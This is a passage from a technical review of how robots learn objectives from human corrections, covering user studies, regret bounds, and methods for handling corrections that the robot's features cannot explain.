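Before their user study, Jain and colleagues tested their perceptron on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks. Experts rated 2,100 household and 1,300 checkout trajectories on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings only to evaluate how well the algorithm ranked the trajectories, not to train it.

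The main measure, nDCG@1, comes from web search. It divides the rating of the trajectory that the robot ranks first by the best rating available. A robot that ranks a trajectory rated 2 first when the best is rated 5 gets 0.4. No choice gets less than 0.2, because ratings run from 1 to 5. The shortfall from 1 is a kind of regret, measured in the experts' ratings instead of a hidden score.

| Method | Checkout tasks | Household tasks |
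|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Online Maximum Margin Planning | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Jain and colleagues' perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The figures are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, starting from an untrained robot, so they include its early mistakes. Online Maximum Margin Planning, which treats every answer as optimal, did worse even though Jain and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by choosing one of its settings with hindsight. On household tasks that depended mainly on how the robot handled the object itself, such as pouring, it scored 0.83 against the perceptron's 0.93. It fell much further behind when nearby objects mattered (0.42 against 0.85) or nearby people did (0.36 against 0.78).

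The researchers also tested whether what the robot had learned on some tasks helped with others. They changed the object, the surroundings, or both. In all three cases, a robot with earlier training ranked trajectories better at first than an untrained one, so some of what the weights captured carried over to the new context. Changing both was harder than changing one. The untrained robot caught up after more feedback on the new task.

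A third comparison method learned directly from the experts' ratings, which would be impractical to collect for every new task. On new tasks, it initially did better than the perceptron, but it couldn't learn from feedback, and the perceptron overtook it after about five rounds.

The slower learning from five random trajectories fits the theory. They are less likely to include a good one, so the person's choice closes less of the gap to the best trajectory.

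### Teaching until satisfied

For the user study, Jain and colleagues recruited seven undergraduates with no connection to the project. Five taught the Baxter checkout robot and two taught the PR2 household robot. Each worked through ten tasks of varying difficulty and gave feedback until they were satisfied with the robot's top-ranked trajectory. They then rated their own and the other users' results from 1 to 5. The table gives each Baxter user's averages.

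| User | Selections per task | Physical corrections per task | Minutes per task | Rating of own results | Rating of others' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

A typical task took about three selections, two physical corrections and 5.5 minutes. Because people used selections more often, Jain and colleagues suspect that selections are easier to give. The counts alone aren't enough to show this, since the two kinds of feedback serve different purposes. People made more physical corrections on the harder tasks, where they needed to fix a particular waypoint.

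The users settled for results that were well short of perfect. They rated their own results 3.8 out of 5 on average, and user 4 stopped at an average of 3.0. The users may have run out of patience, or the planner may have been unable to produce anything better. Either way, the robot got no feedback about the remaining faults.

The ratings provide only weak evidence that the robots had learned personal preferences. Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6 between users' ratings of their own results and of other users' results, and conclude that preferences varied only marginally. This figure ignores which rating was higher. Users 1 and 4 preferred the other users' results to their own, and across all five users, people rated their own results only about 0.2 points higher on average. However, users 4 and 5 gave low scores to the trajectories learned from the experts' ratings,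 so their preferences may have differed from the experts'.

Both PR2 users already knew the software for dragging waypoints on a screen, and they rated their own and each other's results about equally. Jain and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It shows that people outside the project can train the system in minutes, but it did not compare the system with another learning method that users could teach in the same way.

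### Does it help to learn from a push?

Bajcsy and colleagues compared a robot that learned from people's pushes to a conventional compliant robot. Ten people worked with a seven-joint arm that carried a cup for 15 seconds. They taught it to keep the cup upright, to carry it lower and to go around a laptop, and each person did every task twice with each robot.

The researchers showed participants the original path and the desired one, and asked them to correct the robot with as little contact as possible. When the robot learned, people pushed less, spent less time touching it, and got a motion closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). The researchers scored the motion only on the feature that had to change, such as the cup's height.

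Participants rated the learning robot well above the compliant one on three seven-point scales where higher is better: 5.1 against 1.7 for understanding what the person wanted, 5.1 against 1.25 for how little effort it required, and 4.8 against 1.8 for collaboration. They didn't find it any more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the learning robot seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

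The compliant robot was a weak baseline because its design guaranteed that it would return to the wrong path. The study does show that real people's imperfect pushes can improve a robot's objective within a single 15-second motion. However, the robot had only one weight to learn, and the researchers did not report that weight's final value. Losey and colleagues describe the same experiment in their longer paper, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

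### Changing one weight or all of them

Losey and colleagues then ran a second study in which more of the robot's feature weights could be wrong. Its three features were path length, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's angle. Only the weight on table distance was wrong in the first task, and the weight on the cup's angle was also wrong in the second. Twelve people taught the same type of arm with both all-at-once learning and one-at-a-time learning, which updates only the weight on the feature that changed most.

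In this study, the researchers compared the learned weights with the ones they had assigned. They also had the robot plan a new trajectory with its final weights and compared it with the ideal one.

| Measure | One-at-a-time learning with one wrong weight | One-at-a-time learning with two wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | no significant difference | better |
| Regret of the newly planned trajectory | no improvement | lower |
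| Error in the cup's angle | smaller | smaller |
| Error in the distance from the table | larger | smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer | fewer |

One-at-a-time learning was clearly better when two weights were wrong. With one wrong weight, it protected the cup's angle, which had been right from the start, but was worse at correcting the distance from the table. This may be because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, and the rule ignored the information those pushes gave about the distance from the table.

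The match between weights is a dot product, which is a poor measure of weight error because it also increases when a weight is too large. If the true weights are (1, 2), a robot that has learned them exactly gets a dot product of 5, but so does a robot with weights (3, 1), which picks the worst of the three trajectories in the running example. Fixing the weight on path length, as the researchers did in their simulations, would not fix this, because the other weights could still be too large. The errors in angle and distance are more reliable, and they support the same conclusion on the two-weight task.

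The researchers also calculated the regret of the motion the arm made during the lesson. The updating rule had no significant overall effect on this regret, although the results depended partly on the task. Contact time and force didn't differ significantly between the rules either. The two rules had led to different weights but fairly similar motion, perhaps partly because the motion includes the person's own pushes. Someone can keep a badly taught robot on the right path by hand, so regret during the lesson reflects the person's work as well as the robot's objective.

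Participants thought one-at-a-time learning interpreted their corrections better and left them with less to undo, but they didn't feel more successful with it. They knew which rule the robot was using and how the two rules differed, so their expectations may have influenced these answers.

### Corrections with and without a size

Jin and colleagues tested their directional method on 17 people in two computer games. In one, a two-joint arm had to swing around an obstacle to reach a target. In the other, a quadrotor had to fly through a gate and land. Neither robot had information about where the obstacle or gate was, so people had to steer the robots with key presses. The directional method used only which key they pressed and when. The magnitude-based update also treated a longer press as a stronger correction, up to a maximum.

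Each person played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method was running. A round failed if the robot hadn't completed the task after 20 corrections with the arm or 15 with the quadrotor.

| Measure | Arm, directional | Arm, magnitude-based | Quadrotor, directional | Quadrotor, magnitude-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97.65% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Failed rounds out of 85 | 2 | 17 | 5 | 15 |
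| Corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 | 3.27 | 12.20 |
| Failed rounds before a player succeeded steadily | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.24 |

All the differences were significant except the last one for the quadrotor. Ten of the 17 participants also said the robot with the directional method felt much smarter.

The difference in success rates depends on the limits on corrections. Successful quadrotor rounds with the magnitude-based update took 12.2 corrections on average, so some of the failed rounds might have succeeded with a limit above 15. The difference in the number of corrections is harder to explain away, because the averages leave out failed rounds, which used every allowed correction, and the magnitude-based update had more of those.

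It is less clear whether the result applies to physical pushes. How long someone holds a key is a crude substitute for force, and a person pushing a real arm can feel it resist and see how far it has moved. The directional method may have performed better partly because the keyboard conveyed the direction of a correction well but its size badly.

The games had no true weights to recover. A round ended as soon as the robot completed the task, and Jin and colleagues print the weights from one such round with the arm:

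| Stage | Squared angle, joint 1 | Angle, joint 1 | Squared angle, joint 2 | Angle, joint 2 | Squared torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| After three corrections | 0.50 | 1.48 | 0.36 | −2.00 | 0.25 |

Two of the five weights were still at the midpoint of their allowed range. Even if each of the three corrections had halved the region of possible weights, an eighth of it would have remained. The player had taught the arm to avoid the obstacle, but many other combinations of weights would probably have avoided it too. Jin and colleagues also noticed that different players succeeded with different corrections.

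They also tested the method on a real quadrotor, with one volunteer who had practised in the game. The quadrotor first flew past the right side of the gate, then too low. On the third flight it stopped itself just before hitting a pillar, but the volunteer had already pressed a key to correct it. The fourth flight went through the gate and landed on the target. This shows that the method can work on real hardware, but one run with one person is too little to estimate how often it would.

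### A drone that learned one edge of a gate

Xie and colleagues tested their method for learning safety constraints with 15 people, all new to the tasks. Participants taught a drone to fly through a narrow gate in one game and a robot arm to reach through a slot in another. Each person had ten trials per game and could make up to 25 corrections per trial. The drone passed a trial only if it then reached changing targets six times in a row without a collision.

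The success rate was 89.3% in both games, or 134 of 150 trials. Successful trials took an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. The study didn't include a competing method, so it shows that people can use the system but not that it is better than an alternative. Failures usually followed several wrong corrections, such as an early "up" when the drone needed to go down. The method can't recover weights that such mistakes rule out.

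The same people then taught a real robot arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They could grab any part of the arm, which went limp when touched, and move it to a better pose. The researchers kept the pot's nozzle sealed until the participant was satisfied with the motion, then opened it and weighed the water the robot poured. A trial succeeded if the robot poured more than 50 grams.

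People succeeded in 63 of these 75 trials (84%), with an average of 6.88 corrections. Xie and colleagues suggest that pouring needed fewer corrections than the arm game because a wider range of constraints would work, and because people could see a real arm's motion better than one on a screen. They also suspect that some participants were too cautious around the hardware to correct it effectively.

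In the drone game, the researchers averaged the learned weights and compared the resulting safety boundary with the actual gate. The boundary matched the gate's top edge but not its bottom edge. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept approaching the top edge and people kept correcting it there. It had little reason to go near the bottom edge, so it received almost no corrections there. According to Xie and colleagues, the drone would fail if someone placed a target below the gate.

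The theory predicts this result when the tasks leave part of the objective untested. The drone flew safely to the targets it had, so an owner could not have learned about the missing edge from its success rate. Xie and colleagues propose more varied targets, which would prompt corrections along the whole boundary.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

Those studies used the path or direction of a correction to update the robot's objective. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) asked what else a robot can learn from the timing of a correction.

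They trained a neural network to predict that moment from the robot's planned motion and a possible goal position for its gripper. At each time step, the network receives seven measurements, including how far the robot is from a smooth path to the goal, how directly it is heading there, and how easily an observer could guess where it is going. The network then estimates the probability that the person has intervened by that time.

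The robot can also use these predictions in reverse, to infer the person's goal from when they intervene. Suppose a cup belongs on either the left or the right shelf, and the robot considers both equally likely. If the person would step in at this moment with probability 0.3 when the cup belongs on the right, and 0.1 when it belongs on the left, then an intervention now raises the probability of the right shelf from 50% to 75%, even before the person moves the arm.

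Wang and colleagues compared three versions of this inference, which used the timing alone, the position and movement of the arm alone, or both. Timing improved the robot's early estimate of the goal, when the only other evidence was where the person took hold and which way they started to move. It added little to the precise estimate after the correction ended, probably because the place where the person let go was already good evidence of the goal.

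The timing of corrections also depends on what the person thinks of the robot. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people tended to step in sooner when the robot appeared more competent, and some of their corrections were unnecessary. A robot could therefore be wrong to treat an early correction as a sign of a serious mistake.

None of these results measures weight error. They show how well a model predicts when people step in or where they want the gripper to go, but not how people would trade distance from the laptop against keeping the cup level.

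### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When someone pulls a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from everything beside the laptop, so the correction alone doesn't show which object the person wanted the arm to avoid. To resolve this ambiguity, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose replaying the robot's motion unchanged in a virtual scene while the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable.

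The earlier example of a laptop with a notebook beside it shows why this could help. Moving the arm might increase its clearance from both objects by 0.5, so the perceptron would add 0.5 to both weights. If the person slides only the laptop away, the arm's clearance from the laptop increases by 0.5 and its clearance from the notebook stays the same, so only the laptop's weight changes. The person can separate the two objects instead of waiting for the robot to come across a table where they already lie apart.

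Ngui and colleagues train neural networks instead of using the perceptron. Each training sequence runs from a bad situation, such as the gripper above the laptop, to a good one, and the network learns a feature whose value should fall along the sequence. One version, the relational model, receives the gripper's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop left changes its input in the same way as moving the gripper right. Two other versions also connect the objects to each other and learn the relevant relations instead of being given them.

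The most informative test put a cup next to the laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the sequences moved the robot, all the networks learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood, rather than the laptop itself. When the sequences moved the laptop instead, the relational model came close to the correct feature. The two other versions learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method without the extra information about objects failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

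In a separate test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it carried an open cup. The test used robot movements, along with examples in which the robot carried a closed cup and the person had no preference. The two networks with connections between objects had almost no error for the closed cup, while the older method learned the same rule for both cups. So the best design depended on the preference, and only the laptop tests provide evidence for moving objects.

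These experiments had no outside participants. Ngui and colleagues produced all the sequences themselves and knew which feature each was supposed to teach. They argue that only the moved object can explain an edit, because the robot's motion hasn't changed. But a real user might move a laptop because it is easier to reach than the arm, or put it down next to a vase and accidentally change a second relation. Ngui and colleagues plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

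## Corrections that the robot's features cannot explain

When the robots in earlier sections learned the wrong weights, the cause was usually that several objectives fitted the feedback, and more varied tasks could settle which was right. Under misspecification, the person cares about something the robot doesn't measure. No objective in the robot's hypothesis space matches the person's, so the robot can't learn the right one however many corrections it gets. The two failures are easy to confuse at first, because some set of weights will usually fit the first few corrections.

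### A push away from the person

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body while it carries a cup. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Because the push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, the robot infers that the person wants the cup carried lower.

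Suppose the robot's only feature is how close its arm is to the table, but the person cares only about how far the arm is from their body. The arm can take three paths.

| Path | Closeness to the table (measured) | Distance from the person (not measured) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The weight on closeness starts at zero, so all paths tie, and the robot proposes the high one because it comes first in the list. The person pushes the arm onto the middle path. That raises closeness by 0.4, so the perceptron update raises the weight to 0.4. The robot now takes the low path, which passes near the person. They push the arm back to the middle path, the weight returns to zero, and the cycle starts again. Regret alternates between 0.6 and 0.5 forever, although every correction is the best possible.

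Any positive weight fits the first push, but the second push requires a negative weight, so no weight fits both. If the low path had not been available, the robot would have proposed the middle path from round 2 onwards, and nobody would have noticed that it had learned the wrong thing. If the robot had also had a feature for distance from the person, the first push would have changed the two weights to (0.4, 0.6), and the robot would have chosen the middle path from then on.

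### The regret bound gets a floor

*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2016) extends the coactive theorem to learners that lack some of the person's features. Its examples are products and holiday trips, but the proof applies equally to trajectories. Its w⋆ covers everything the person cares about, including what the learner can't measure.

The first half of the original proof, which limits how fast the weights grow, survives. The second half fails, because the weight changes no longer add up to the person's total improvement. They capture only the part of each improvement that shows up in the known features. Teso and colleagues call the rest ηₜ:

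ηₜ = true improvement − improvement due to the known features

Adding the missing part back gives

REG ≤ 2R‖w⋆‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ (ξₜ + ηₜ)

So ηₜ enters the bound exactly as the slack ξₜ does, even though the person has done nothing wrong. In the example, the person's improvement comes entirely from the missing feature, so ηₜ alternates between 0.6 and 0.5. With α = 1 and no slack, the bound is 0.76 after 100 rounds and 0.57 after 10,000. It approaches 0.55, the robot's actual loss per round.

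The floor is often lower than this, because ηₜ is zero whenever the person accepts a proposal and negative when a correction makes the missing features worse. A positive floor means that the theorem no longer rules out persistent regret, but it doesn't prove that regret will persist.

Teso and colleagues found persistent regret in a simulation of 20 users who each cared about 50 features. A coactive learner with all 50 features reached a median regret of zero after 11 rounds, while learners with fixed subsets of 20% to 80% of the features never reached zero.

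### What "true weights" can still mean

One meaning is the person's weights over everything they care about. In the example, these are 0 for closeness to the table and 1 for distance from their body. The robot could in principle learn the correct weights for the features it has, and an experimenter could measure its error on those weights. Learning them wouldn't help much here, because a weight of 0 on closeness to the table makes all three paths tie.

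"True weights" can also mean the best stand-in, the weights on the robot's own features that lead to the least regret over a given set of tasks. In the example, any positive weight is a best stand-in because it makes the robot always choose the low path, which loses 0.5 per round. The person has no opinion about the table, yet a robot that prefers low paths serves them slightly better than one that doesn't. If the middle and low paths were the only options, the best stand-in would be negative. Stand-in weights depend on the tasks as well as the person, so a robot may need different ones in another kitchen.

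An analyst could keep the original theorem and measure regret by the stand-in's own score. With a weight of 1 and α = 0.5, every second answer then needs a slack of 0.4, and the bound cannot fall below 0.4. With a weight of 0, the stand-in rates all paths equally, so regret and slack are both zero in every round. The person still loses 0.55 per round, so a low bound on this regret does not guarantee a low loss for the person.

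### Learning less from a puzzling push

Bobu and colleagues make the robot more cautious when its features explain a correction poorly. From each correction, the robot estimates β, the Boltzmann model's measure of a person's reliability, which other methods fix in advance. The robot treats a low β as a sign that its features may be inadequate.

Ideally, the robot would keep a joint belief about β and the weights. The longer 2020 account, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, does this for demonstrations, using 19 candidate weight vectors and nine values of β. If even the best candidates have a low β, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. This calculation is too slow to run during a push, so the researchers split it into stages for corrections.

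The robot first deforms its planned trajectory according to the push, as in Bajcsy and colleagues' method, and computes the features of the result. Next, it searches for the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature values. If u is the actual push and u* the gentlest one, the estimate is

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ measures how much they dislike effort. The reasoning is that people don't waste effort. If someone wanted the cup lower, they would push down, so a mostly sideways push that lowers the cup a little was probably about something else.

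Suppose k = 2, λ = 1, and only the downward part of a push changes the robot's feature. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways wastes little effort, and β̂ is 1. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways wastes more, and β̂ falls to 0.06.

The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push. For this it needs recordings of real pushes whose purpose the researchers know, from which they estimate how β̂ is distributed when the relevant feature is present and when it is missing. Finally, the robot changes its weights:

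new w = w + gα [Φ(y_H) − Φ(y_R)]

This is the usual update with an extra factor g between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 1 if the features probably explain the push and close to 0 if they probably don't. Its exact value also depends on how well the feature change fits the new weights, so the robot has to solve for g and the weights together.

Because people often change several features by accident, the robot estimates β̂ separately for each one. This could lower the estimates for someone who deliberately corrects two known features with one diagonal push, since half of the effort seems wasted when each feature is considered alone. β̂ also depends on the strength of the push. Doubling the first push to 6 units down and 2 sideways cuts β̂ from 1 to 0.25, although the direction is the same.

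Being cautious about corrections doesn't remove the floor on regret. In the three-path example, a robot that ignored every push would keep taking the high path and lose 0.6 per round, slightly more than the robot that kept learning the wrong thing. Ignoring a push helps when the weights it would have changed were already right.

### Testing the cautious robot with people

Bobu and colleagues first recorded 12 people pushing a robot arm to change the angle of the cup it carried, or the cup's distance from the table or the person. The robot did not learn during these recordings. The researchers then analysed the recordings with different sets of features. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes about a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would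 have learned preferences that the person did not intend.

Twelve people then took part in a user study. None had used this robot before, and ten had a technical background. Each person taught both the cautious robot and one that always applied the full update, without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the desired path and, when a feature was missing, also asked them to correct any unwanted side effects.

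| Measure | Feature present | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | lower for the cautious robot (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled during learning | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) | shorter for the cautious robot (p = 0.0025) |

Regret here is the difference between the features of the actual trajectory and those of the ideal one, not a difference in score. The total distance the weights move is a sign of unintended learning, because back-and-forth changes add to that total.

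In the survey, participants reported fewer signs of unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, with the cautious robot (p = 0.0046). Their ratings didn't differ significantly on how well the robots completed the task or understood what they wanted. This is plausible because the cautious robot didn't learn the missing preference either. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same study, so they count as one piece of evidence.

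The method can also be confidently wrong. In a test from the 2020 paper, 12 people guided the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot could not measure. Some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid it. Paths that ignored the laptop correctly left the robot uncertain. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, but avoiding the laptop still looked like the best explanation.

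### Asking for a new feature

A robot that may be missing a feature can ask the person for it. Teso and colleagues' algorithm checks after each answer whether any weights fit all the feedback so far. If none do, it asks the person why they prefer their version and adds the reason as a new feature with a weight of zero. In the three-path example, it would ask after the second push. In the simulation with 50 features, the algorithm started with two, acquired about 30 and reached a median regret of zero after 41 rounds.

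People can't always write a feature as a formula the robot can use, so *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets them demonstrate it. When β̂, the robot's estimate of how well its features explain a correction, falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for feature traces. To teach it about a laptop, for example, the person places the gripper above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

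The feature's value should fall steadily along each trace, so every pair of points on a trace gives the robot a comparison. A trace of 39 points, the average length in the tests, gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these, with the added condition that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. The robot then returns to the push that its existing features could not explain and updates its weights with the new feature included.

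The researchers compared this method (FERL) with a neural network that learned the whole objective from demonstrations. An expert supplied the data for both. FERL's objective was closer to the true one in all three tasks, and the trajectories it produced scored better.

They then asked 12 people to teach three features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor, because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. The features these people taught were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random ones. Even with these features, FERL learned a more accurate objective than the network trained on expert demonstrations, although an expert still supplied the corrections that set FERL's weights. All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Somebody who pushes an arm away on instinct may find it harder to say what the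 missing feature is, and a quality such as comfort may be hard to demonstrate at all.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends FERL to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person teaches the features one at a time, then shows how to combine them.

Feature traces may not be the most efficient use of a person's effort. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey gave FERL ten traces from a simulated person for each missing feature. Their own networks received no traces and still did better whenever a feature was missing. Traces can also be ambiguous in the same way as pushes. FERL was the older method that failed to learn about the laptop when Ngui and colleagues tested it with a cup beside the laptop.

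### Letting people say what they mean

Recent work uses language to find missing features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person might tell the robot not to spill coffee on the laptop. A language model checks whether the existing features cover the instruction and, if they don't, writes code for a new one. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. The robot learns the weights separately, from demonstrations.

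In simulated navigation tasks that only required adding a feature, this system and an earlier one that could only add features both scored a perfect 1.00. When the task also required broadening and removing features, this system scored 0.99 and the earlier one 0.69. Twelve people typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated this system higher for understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047).

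The language model relies on common sense, so it handles unusual personal preferences poorly. The system also does not use what a sentence implies about the weights. For example, if the robot already has a feature for the laptop, it learns nothing new from the words "stay even further away".

Explaining a correction in words can help even when no feature is missing. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a robot arm that learned from pushes alone had a normalised weight error of 0.102, and adding a spoken or written explanation reduced it to 0.044. Using the explanation without the weight update from the push gave about the same error (0.043), but the language model had still received a description of the push, so this result does not show the effect of words alone.

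### A missing feature or a clumsy person?

A low β̂ may mean only that the person pushed badly. The 2020 paper notes that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. In one of its tests, the robot had a feature for distance from the table, defined so that the ideal motion drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like poor teaching. The robot was uncertain what they wanted when it had only one demonstration, but it inferred the right answer from all 12 together.

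The recorded pushes provide some evidence against the objection. The researchers analysed the same pushes with and without the relevant feature, so differences in skill can't explain why β̂ was higher with it. But β̂ was higher only on average. Estimates from pushes about known features varied widely, and a single low estimate could come from either poor skill or a missing feature.

Repeated corrections should help distinguish random slips from a missing feature, because slips point in different directions while a missing feature keeps producing the same kind of discrepancy. But some clumsiness is habitual. Losey and colleagues' simulated person, for example, kept pulling the cup closer, and a robot could mistake such a habit for a preference. Teso and colleagues tried a rule that estimated whether contradictions in the feedback came from noise or from missing features. It did no better than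 their simple check, which in principle can trigger a request for a new feature after every answer if the person is noisy.

How much the confusion matters depends on what the robot does next. If the robot only learns less from the correction, the confusion hardly matters, since a small update is sensible in both cases. If the robot asks for ten feature traces, a clumsy person has to teach a feature that doesn't exist, or one the robot already has.

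Asking a short question first would take less effort. Merker and colleagues replace the single β with a separate value for each feature, so the model can represent a person who is careful about the cup's angle but careless about the laptop. Features that vary a lot between demonstrations are the ones the person may have neglected, and the robot names them before it asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real arm, 12 people knew all four aims of the task from the start. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations raised its normalised score by 0.021. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour. These are small changes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. The robot can name only features it already has, so a person who wants the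 arm to keep its distance from their body would still have to bring that up themselves.
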